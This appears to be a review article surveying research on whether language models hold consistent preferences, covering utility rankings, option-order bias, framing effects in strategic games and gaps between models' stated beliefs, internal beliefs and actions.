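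Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them and four sets of outcomes: religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average and never less than 88.9%. Size made little difference among these models. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6%, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4%. When nearly every model scores this well, the test is no longer much use for measuring what further scale adds.

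### Option order

Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from the layout of the question. A model has an option-order bias if it favours an option because of its position or label. An ordinary A/B question can't distinguish these two causes, because Option A also comes first. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) separates them by having models choose among meaningless codes, such as ZK and QT, in changing orders. A model that keeps choosing ZK wherever it appears has a label preference, and one that keeps choosing the first code has a position preference.

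Mazeika and colleagues found order effects even in the strongest models they tested. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In their example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. When they raised the money to $10,000 or cut it to $1,000, it chose the same outcome in both orders. Pooling the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the fitted ranking more accurate for a wide range of models.

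The evidence also fits a less interesting explanation, in which Option A gets a small constant advantage that matters only when two outcomes are nearly equal. Pooling across orders would cancel that advantage too, so the ranking holds under either explanation. But the pooled ranking is an average over orders, and an agent in a simulation sees its options once, in one order. If two options are close, that order may determine which one the agent chooses.

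### Portfolios and irrelevant options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured these effects with investment choices. Twelve models chose between portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), for example a 5% return with a 10% deviation or a 12% return with a 20% deviation. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. For open models, the researchers read the score the network gave to each label. For the others, they mostly repeated the question and counted the answers.

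Every model ranked a portfolio with a higher return and less risk above one that was worse on both counts. To test transitivity, the researchers took sets of three portfolios in which the model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether it preferred the first to the third. Eleven of the 12 models did so in 95.7% to 100% of the sets after a correction for option order, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%.

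The same models did badly when the researchers offered the same portfolio as both A and B. A score of 1 means an even split between the labels, and 0 means that everything goes to one label. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, but GPT-4o scored 0.009, and Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000 to three decimal places. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias doesn't harm the investor when the portfolios are identical, because the investor gets the same thing either way.

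The weakest results came from a test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This rule, which differs from the independence axiom for gambles, requires that the odds between two options stay the same when a third option, worse than both, is added. The index is 2 / (1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change. If a model favours A over B by four to one, but only by two to one once a worse Option C is added, r is 2 and the index is 0.67. Scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, about a fifteenfold change in the odds, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, a change of about 17%. Such a change often leaves the favourite in place. A model that preferred A by a thousand to one will still choose it at seventy to one, so the instability mostly affects choices between options that are close.

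Indecision inflates both of these scores. A program that chose at random would split identical portfolios evenly and ignore Option C, so it would score a perfect 1 on both. Llama 3.1 8B came close to choosing at random. The same improvement in a portfolio shifted its scores about forty times less than it shifted Gemma 4 31B's. This also makes the effect of model size harder to interpret. In the two families tested at two sizes, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, the larger model had fewer cycles but was more affected by the irrelevant option. The larger models may have become more sensitive to layout, or they may only have had stronger preferences for the layout to disturb.

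A model can have strong preferences and still choose consistently. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a nearly risk-neutral utility function. On menus it had not seen in training, its choices closely matched the target, and it responded about 25 times more strongly to differences between portfolios than before. It scored 0.994 on identical portfolios, 0.948 on irrelevant alternatives and 1.000 on transitivity. A second version, trained to avoid risk, did better than the original on identical portfolios but slightly worse on the other two tests.

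### Small steps up a ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for inconsistency among outcomes that differ only slightly. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For example, the first version might be a country that tolerates criticism of its government in private, and the seventh a country that broadcasts such criticism on state television. If a model prefers the fourth version to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer the fifth version to that outcome. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle: it ranks the fifth version above the fourth, the fourth above the unrelated outcome, and the unrelated outcome above the fifth.

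The researchers had models choose between each of the seven versions on a ladder and a fixed outcome, twenty times per pair, using 100 ladders and 30 fixed outcomes. A model passes for a given ladder and fixed outcome only if its rate of choosing the ladder version never falls as the versions get better. On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. When they chose directly between two versions on the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They usually ranked the versions correctly, then, but often didn't follow that ranking when comparing the versions with a fixed outcome.

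| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, might make the small model more consistent than the larger one. They also note that distillation makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning helped five of the six models in the table, and it helped the GPT-5.4 family most.

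A single small dip among seven win rates counts as a failure, even if the curve otherwise climbs. Smooth rising curves fit the actual ones closely, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on average. However, a model passes if its win rate never changes, for instance because it always chooses the ladder outcome. This affects how to read the top of the table, because Claude Opus 4.6's curves were unusually flat. Only 58% of them showed a statistically clear rise with reasoning on, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also made clear rises less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may come from flatter curves. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which people and GPT-5.5 checked, and this could have given it a small advantage.

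The ladder results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A version's position on its ladder helped predict choices the researchers had held back, so the models did follow a rough order. But a ranking can predict nine choices in ten and still fail on fine differences, which often decide negotiations. The failures also cluster by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues propose that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If so, more data of the same kind would not necessarily remove the failures.

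### Reasoning before choosing

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether several model families satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Across families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that didn't. The researchers conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found in such models. But Buchanan and Foster's task, choosing between portfolios with two numbers each, is simple, while some of the tasks in *Sparks of Rationality* set an explicit goal, so a model could also fail them by miscalculating.

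Reasoning may change the ranking itself as well as how consistently a model follows it. Tak and colleagues studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. Over many choices between a certain sum and a gamble, it closely followed the rule of taking the higher average payoff. Under that rule, a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, is better than $5 for certain. All 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models, which answered without reasoning, gave up some return to avoid risk. Both attitudes are consistent with the axioms, but a company that tests a model with reasoning off and deploys it with reasoning on may get an agent with a different attitude to risk.

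A role can have the same effect. When Tak and colleagues told the model to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A role can therefore greatly change a model's choices while leaving them nearly as consistent.

### Training towards the axioms

Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews proposes penalizing a model for violating the axioms, with the penalty calculated from the model's own answers, so no human has to label the right ones. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $2 and loaves $1, it buys four apples and two loaves. When the prices switch, it buys two apples and four loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its choices imply that each basket is better than the other.

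A standard index of consistency measures how far the tester must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink to 80% of their size, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices which pass the underlying test fit some utility function, and that choices which fail it fit none that always values having more. Andrews describes a similar penalty for choices under uncertainty, based on whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain them.

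The proposal includes no training experiment, so it does not show how much such a penalty would improve an agent's conduct. Earlier results give reasons for caution. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on this index, but the test used only two goods and few budgets, so contradictions had little chance to appear. Another study found that assigning the model a specialist role, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its consistency. A model could also avoid the penalty by following a mechanical rule, such as always spending half its money on each good. It would then pass every test of this kind without revealing anything about what the person it shops for wants. Andrews accepts that coherence is not enough and intends the penalties to supplement other training.

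### When the model can decline to choose

The most disputed finding in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between saving different numbers of people in different countries, fitted a curve for each country, and calculated exchange rates from the curves.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created this hierarchy. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between the same 11 countries on two scales. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

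This result weakens the claim about lives but does not refute it. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, and they did not test the findings on cycles or on the fit across 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also expected a model to deny such a preference when asked directly, and they argue that many indirect choices reveal it. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent, its forced choices, pooled over both orders of the options, should have split evenly instead of producing a hierarchy. It therefore has some preference, but how strong that preference is remains an open question.

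The exchange rate is a poor guide to how strongly a model prefers saving lives in one country over another. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of saving N lives in a country as a·ln(N) + b. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.23 higher for Japan than for the United States. The exchange rate is then about ten American lives to one Japanese life. But if the spread in the random-utility formula is 1, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life in only 59% of its replies. It also chooses ten lives over one in the same country only 59% of the time. A tenfold exchange rate can thus come from a weak preference between countries combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives. The researchers report that the curves fit well, but they could also fit well in this case.

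Wording and format matter beyond this example. Khan and colleagues had five models compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for a rationale before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, replacing A and B with other labels, and placing them inside long software logs. The rankings stayed highly correlated throughout. But these checks all kept the choice between two options, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the kind of answer the model could give, so a ranking that is stable within one format may not carry over to another.

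### From a ranking to values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the consistent rankings that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. As further evidence, they report that a simple statistical predictor, trained on a network's internal activity, could predict the utility of an outcome in large models but hardly at all in the smallest. This suggests that the ranking corresponds to something inside the network. It doesn't show that the network uses the ranking to decide, since a network that understands text will also represent how desirable people find things. They also report that when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This comes closer to showing that models use the ranking, although naming a painting has no consequences for the model.

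In the same paper, the researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B make the choices as various American politicians. Its rankings correlated at 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. The same model can therefore rank outcomes very differently depending on its role. The ranking it gives with no role assigned may belong to the assistant character that post-training selected. A tester who wants to predict how a simulated minister will choose has to measure the ranking the model gives in that role.

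A model acting for someone else also has to judge that person's preferences consistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a person's preferences in plain language and asked for numerical judgments, such as how much that person would pay for a flight or a hotel. The answers were far from consistent with any single utility function. Putting a price on an option requires more than picking the better of two, and a model that negotiates for a client has to do both.

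The forced choices in *Utility Engineering* also have no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the task they chose. The models still had stable preferences, for example for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, so the trend with capability extends to choices that commit a model to some work. But preferring one task to another doesn't show that a model will work towards an outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found rankings that predicted 94% of choices, then used them in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

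## Whether the same game gets the same choice when it is described differently

A model's ranking of outcomes helps predict its moves only if it makes the same choices when the story changes but the payoffs don't. Two governments limiting missiles and two neighbours sharing a well can face the same payoffs, and the simulation's writer chooses which story the model reads. To test whether the story affects the model's choices, researchers keep the options and payoffs fixed, change the framing (the story around them) and compare the results.

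### Scoring the effect of a story

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) calls a framing payoff-equivalent if its actions match those of the original game one for one and every combination of actions gives each player the same payoff as before. For example, "cooperate" can become "sign the treaty" and "defect" can become "build the missiles" if the payoffs stay the same, so that signing while the rival builds earns what cooperating with a defector earned. Adding a deadline to a crisis game may break this equivalence, because it can change what the players gain by waiting.

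The tester runs each story many times and compares how often the model takes each action. Let p(a) be the share of runs with action a under one story, q(a) its share under the other, and m(a) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two sets of shares are:

D = ½ Σ p(a) log₂(p(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σ q(a) log₂(q(a)/m(a))

The sums run over the available actions, and an action that never occurs under a story adds nothing to that story's sum. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two stories never lead to the same action. The robustness score is 1 − D. With more than two stories, the score uses the pair that differs most.

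### Chief executives and friends

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no models themselves. They applied the score to an older experiment, in which Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four games under five stories, 300 times for each combination. The models had to answer with a single letter, C or D. These were the points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the model's own first:

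| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Model chooses C (cooperates)** | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| **Model chooses D (defects)** | 10, 2 | 3, 3 |

GPT-4 cooperated in 0 of 300 runs when the game was described as a meeting between two chief executives, and in about 296 when it was described as a talk between two friends choosing a code of conduct. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed these counts from published charts, so the counts could be slightly off.

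The cooperation rates are 0 in the business story and 0.987 in the friends story, which average 0.493. In the business story, only defection contributes, giving log₂(1/0.507), or about 0.98. In the friends story, cooperation contributes 0.987 × log₂ 2 = 0.987 and defection contributes about −0.070, for a total of 0.917. D is the average of 0.98 and 0.917, about 0.95, so the robustness score is about 0.05 out of 1.

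The score drops only slightly for smaller shifts. GPT-3.5 cooperated in almost four times as many runs under the friends story (97) as under the business story (26), but it still scores about 0.93.

A high score also doesn't show that a model plays well. In a game called Prisoner's Delight, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19% of the business runs and 43% of the runs between friends. It mostly defected regardless of the payoffs, which made it look stable. A model that always defected would score a perfect 1, and so would one that tossed a coin, given enough runs. The score compares stories within one game, so it doesn't show whether a model plays every game the same way. To find that out, a tester also has to change the payoffs and see whether the model's choices change.

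GPT-4 cooperated in all 600 runs of Prisoner's Delight, and Lorè and Heydari found that the game influenced its choices more than the story did, while the story mattered more for GPT-3.5. Averaged over the four games, though, GPT-4 was less consistent across these two stories, despite being the more competent model. Its robustness score is about 0.50, compared with about 0.95 for GPT-3.5. (Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report higher scores because they shrink every effect by 30% as a precaution.)

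### Do the points include the friendship?

GPT-4 cooperated in nearly every run between friends, which is a mistake if only points matter. Defecting earns 10 points instead of 5 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 2 against a defector, whatever C and D stand for. Lorè and Heydari warn that people could use clever framing to manipulate these models, and that a model may not detect that an adversary has chosen the framing for strategic reasons. A supplier who opens a negotiation with such a model by recalling an old friendship might get a better price without offering anything in return.

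A model that changes its choice when the description changes can be defended on the grounds that a story about friends conveys what the players care about. In an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, people also cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. Lorè and Heydari themselves say that departures from equilibrium show sensitivity to context and should not count as "irrationality".

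The prompts in the preprint *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) support this defence to some extent. The chief executive's goal is to make the largest profit for the firm, while the friend's goal is to choose the code that most benefits the friendship and fits the player's personal values. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, it wrote that the friendship would "carry weight beyond this interaction", even if it ended up with fewer points. They caution that such explanations may not match the process that produced the choice.

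Both prompts state that the goal is measured in points and instruct the model to get the highest possible score. Taken literally, this means the 10 points for betraying a friend already include any damage to the friendship, so GPT-4 counted that damage twice. But a measure of friendship that scores betrayal twice as high as loyalty is hard to take seriously. The model had to decide whether to follow the point values or the story, and the prompt supported either choice.

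Simple kindness doesn't fully explain GPT-4's choice to cooperate either. Suppose GPT-4 counted the friend's points equally with its own. If the friend cooperates, cooperating is worth 5 + 5 = 10 and defecting is worth 10 + 2 = 12. If the friend defects, cooperating is worth 12 and defecting is worth 6. A player with these values should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of the friend cooperating is below 75%, but GPT-4 wrote that the friend would probably cooperate. To justify cooperating with a friend who was sure to cooperate, it would have to value the friend's points at more than 1⅔ times its own, or value loyalty for its own sake. Many people value loyalty that way, but a tester would need evidence from other choices that the model does.

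### Stories with and without numbers

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark, *GT-HARMBENCH*, which covers far more stories and more recent models. They had GPT-5.1 write scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks and kept 1,535 of them. Fifteen models played both sides of each scenario. In one, a defence minister must either limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. The original stories describe the payoffs only in words. A second version adds the payoffs as numbers, and a third drops the story and shows only the numbers, with the options renamed Action A and Action B.

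Cobben and colleagues compared the first two versions on 14 models, using the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Showing the numbers raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and cut socially best choices, those with the highest total payoff, by 10.6 points. The effect varied by model. Socially best choices fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and rose in Grok 4.1 Fast.

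Removing the story had a much larger effect. These are the shares of Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios in which both sides cooperated:

| Model | Story only | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% |

When the story was removed from the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation fell from about 50% to about 3% across the 14 models with results for both versions. In Chicken, the share of socially best outcomes rose by 2 percentage points on average. Without a story, the models mostly followed the payoffs rather than becoming reckless. The payoffs favour defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken a head-on crash has the worst payoff.

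The collapse in cooperation may be less incoherent than it looks, because the stories contain things that the payoff numbers leave out. In one scenario, a psychiatrist decides whether to explain the risks of a trial drug properly or hurry patients into signing the consent form. The payoff matrix covers only this psychiatrist and a colleague at another hospital, so a player who cares about the patients faces a different problem in each version. However, the stories also state the narrator's own ranking of the outcomes. The defence minister calls accelerating while the rival holds back "my best outcome", so a model that plays this minister faithfully should accelerate. Grok 4.1 Fast did, while Claude 4.5 Opus chose to limit the weapons, perhaps because it was following the values of the assistant character instead of the minister's.

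Adding numbers to an unchanged story is a fairer test, because the story still includes the patients. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the overall share of socially best choices typically moved by only 1.6 points when Cobben and colleagues repeated the tests. They suggest that visible payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. If the numbers make the scenario look like a game theory exercise, the model may have switched to playing a student who knows the expected answer. That would help explain its behaviour, but a company that wants its agent to protect patients would still have a problem if adding a table of payoffs made the agent stop.

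Shuffling the options in pure coordination games, where two players who cannot communicate must pick the same one, lowered success by 10.5 points on average, from about 85% (guessing would give 50%). GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only 3 to 6 points. Option-order bias is usually a defect, but it can be useful in these games because picking the first option is a sensible rule as long as both players see the same order. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, reasoned that "Alpha" was the natural meeting point because it came first in both the text and the alphabet.

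*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game, in which players decide how much of an allowance to put into a shared pot, as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B barely changed its behaviour, contributing 93.5% of its tokens in the original and 94.0% in the retelling. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, the share of free riders fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The paper describes the core behaviour as unchanged. o1-mini did remain much less cooperative than Llama, but a fall of nearly 24 points is a sizeable change.

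### Military advice in free text

Free-form answers can show more inconsistency than a choice between two letters. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) asked five models, now several generations old, to advise a president in their own words during a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The researchers compared the answers in pairs with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and subtracted the result from 1, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts about 1. In a calibration test on ordinary questions, swapping in synonyms gave a score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. The researchers took 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in substance.

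Shrivastava and colleagues state in their abstract that rewording a prompt at temperature 0 could change answers more than random sampling did, but their detailed results support a weaker claim. Twenty prompts with the same meaning in different words produced about as much inconsistency at temperature 0 as repeating one prompt at temperature 0.2, and for GPT-4 they produced less. Repeating one prompt at temperature 1.0, the default setting, produced far more. Changing the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised mostly produced about as much inconsistency as repeating one prompt at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8. But a different crisis can call for different advice, and Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a model's knowledge of each setting might affect its decisions.

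The score also measures how much two texts differ, not whether their plans conflict. One answer might recommend a meeting of the UN Security Council and another a hotline to the rival government, and a president could do both. The study still shows that modest rewording can change the advice even at temperature 0, and staff officers would rarely phrase a request the same way twice.

### Experiments that can tell the two apart

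One way to test whether a model changes its choices for sensible reasons is to vary something that carries no information about the players. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. They gave each model the same character, a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, and described it in prose, bullet points or a table. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, it cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose description and 23.0% with the bullet points.

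Slight differences in wording between the bullet points and the prose can't fully explain the result, because the table used almost the same phrases as the bullet points and players who saw it cooperated about 97% of the time. No plausible set of preferences explains why players would cooperate less when given a list than when given a table. This is stronger evidence of incoherence than any of the stories about friends.

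In the same study, changing the story had a smaller effect than changing the layout. Replacing "defect" with "exploit them" and "cooperate" with "cooperate fairly" raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest difference between two stories was 3.3 points, while the largest between two layouts was 77.7 points.

The effect of layout also depends on the opponent. Switching from prose to bullet points changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four simple programs, such as one that always defects, and by 75 points against its copy. Between two copies, one early betrayal can provoke another, so a small difference probably grows. Switching from prose to the table changed cooperation more against the programs (59 points) than against the copy (about 1 point). Two copies that start by cooperating may never reach the situations where the layout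 matters.

Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers decide beforehand which changes in a description ought to matter. Some changes, such as adding bullet points, are easy to classify, but others are not. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that models chose a pre-filled default more often when its wording resembled an instruction and less often when it resembled permission. It is reasonable to follow an instruction more closely than a suggestion, even if the payoffs are the same. These studies were published in October 2026, but the models Ye and colleagues tested are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals, which may behave differently.

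Another approach is to hide which game is being played. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) labelled the two actions GREEN and BROWN so that models would be less likely to recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma and repeat what they had read about it. If a model cooperates under the usual labels but not under the colours, the usual labels probably caused the cooperation. But the colours may also remove a hint about how to treat the other player, so this test works best alongside others.

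A story can also change what a model expects the other player to do, which may justify a different choice. In Lorè and Heydari's version of the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 10 points if the other player cooperates and 2 if not, while defecting earns 5 and 3 in the same two cases. Cooperating is the best response if the other player cooperates with a probability above one in six. A model that expects cooperation from 10% of rival executives and 90% of friends should therefore defect in one story and cooperate in the other. A tester can check for this by asking the model for a forecast under each story. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which repeats questions about an opponent's type with the same payoffs and history but adds a story about a chief executive. Different forecasts cannot justify GPT-4's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting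 is always the best response in that game.

For that game, the story and the goal need to be varied separately. Lorè and Heydari changed both at once, so a follow-up could give the friends the goal of maximising profit and the executives the goal of preserving their relationship. If cooperation depends on the goal, GPT-4 was following its instructions. If it depends on the word "friend", even when the prompt defines the points as already including the value of the friendship, it is hard to avoid the strict verdict that GPT-4's choices are incoherent.

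The tester can also increase the number of points a player gains by betraying a cooperating friend, which was at most 5 for GPT-4 in any of the four games. A player who values loyalty at 6 points should cooperate until the gain reaches 7 and then defect, and should switch at about the same point however the tester words the friendship. A model that never switches may value loyalty more than any gain on offer, or it may be ignoring the payoffs. Repeating the test with two business rivals would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that ignores payoffs would not switch there either.

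## Whether models act on the beliefs and traits they report

A new story can justify a different move if it changes what a player expects from its opponent. This justifies a model's change of move only if the model bases its moves on its forecasts. Researchers use the term "belief-action gap" for the difference between what a model does and what its own beliefs would recommend. A similar problem arises with simulated people, whose conduct should follow from the opinions and character traits they report.

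### From evidence to a move

Suppose a model plays a seller who can hold out for a better price (Up) or settle (Down). Holding out earns 3 points if the buyer gives in (Left) and 0 if the buyer walks away (Right), while settling always earns 2. If the seller thinks the buyer will give in with probability p, holding out earns 3p points on average, which is more than 2 only when p is above two thirds. A seller who forecasts Left at 80% but settles therefore loses 0.4 points on average, and one who forecasts it at 60% but holds out loses 0.2.

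The forecast should in turn follow from what the seller has seen. Suppose soft buyers choose Left with probability 0.8 in every round, tough buyers choose it with probability 0.4, and the seller starts with even odds on the two types. Under Bayes' rule, each move multiplies the odds that the buyer is soft by the probability that a soft buyer would make that move, divided by the probability that a tough buyer would. A Left doubles the odds (0.8 / 0.4), and a Right cuts them to a third (0.2 / 0.6). After Left, Left, Right, the odds are 2 × 2 × ⅓, or 4 to 3, so the probability that the buyer is soft is about 57%.

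| Moves seen | Odds, soft to tough | Chance of a soft buyer | Chance of Left next | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 60% | Down |
| Left | 2 to 1 | 67% | 67% | Either |
| Left, Left | 4 to 1 | 80% | 72% | Up |
| Left, Left, Right | 4 to 3 | 57% | 63% | Down |

The chance of another Left is an average over the two types. In the last row it is 4/7 × 0.8 + 3/7 × 0.4, or about 63%.

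If the model holds out after the third move, it has made a mistake, but the tester has to measure its belief separately to find the cause. The model may have given the Right too little weight and still put the chance of a Left at 70%, in which case its action fits a poor belief. Or it may have the correct forecast and fail to act on it. Unless the prompt tells the seller to earn as many points as possible, caution could also explain a choice, since after two Lefts the seller may prefer a certain 2 points to a gamble that averages 2.16.

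### Stated and internal beliefs

A model's stated forecast comes from a separate run of the network and may not match whatever guides its move. Similarly, an agent may call an attack harmful when asked and attack anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* therefore compares stated beliefs with internal ones. As a network processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers recorded such a list for the last token before the model's move and trained a probe on it, which is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the totals match a fact the researchers know but the prompt doesn't state, such as how often the opponent plays A. They then tested the probe on new games.

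The method requires access to a network's internals, so the researchers used three mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which gave their moves without writing out any reasoning. The models played three kinds of game. In the first, they repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with fixed habits. The second was a simple form of poker in which three players each had one hidden card. The third was The Chameleon, in which four players give one-word clues to a secret word that one of them doesn't know, and then vote on which player that is.

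In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own statements. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method. The models' statements were sometimes only slightly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

"Belief" here means only information that a simple formula, called a probe, can recover from the network. A probe might work out something that the network never did, so the researchers also trained the same kind of formula on the raw facts of the game. This second formula did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the network must have done some of that work itself. But the second formula came close to the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays each action, which takes little more than counting.

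The researchers also tested harder versions of the inference. In the simplest version, the prompt described two possible opponents by how often they play A, as with the two buyers. In the next, each opponent behaved differently in red and blue rounds. In the hardest, the prompt gave only each opponent's payoffs, and the model had to work out how each would behave before comparing that with the record. With the larger models, accuracy at identifying the opponent was above 75% in the simplest version and below 65% in the next. In the hardest, some results were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a more flexible probe declined in the same way.

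The models' moves followed a different pattern. When the prompt stated the payoffs in every version, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response to the true opponent 94% of the time in the hardest version, more often than in the simplest, and Qwen3 32B did so 86% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models may act directly on the payoffs and the record of moves, without identifying the opponent. That would be a reasonable way to play, since the seller only needs to know how likely Left is and can ignore the buyer's type. The scoring may also have been lenient. The hardest version uses zero-sum games, and when an opponent mixes its moves at the equilibrium rate, both of the model's actions have the same expected payoff, so neither is a mistake.

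### Updating over many rounds

To test belief updating, the researchers compared each change in a model's belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. On a logarithmic scale, the odds should move by a fixed amount for each observation:

ln(odds after) − ln(odds before) = ln( P(move | soft) / P(move | tough) )

With the two buyers, a Left should add ln 2 (about 0.69) and a Right should subtract ln 3 (about 1.10). The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over many games, between the actual changes and the required ones. A model can start from a wrong belief and still score 1, so the coefficient measures coherence, not accuracy. A model that always moved half as far as it should would also score 1, so the researchers also report the slope, which would be 0.5 for that model.

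Early in a game, changes in internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule far more closely than changes in stated ones, and Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount. Both kinds of belief then got worse. For internal beliefs, the coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the two-action games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope also dropped below 1, so it increasingly under-reacted to new evidence. Retelling the two-action games as meetings between chief executives did not remove the decline.

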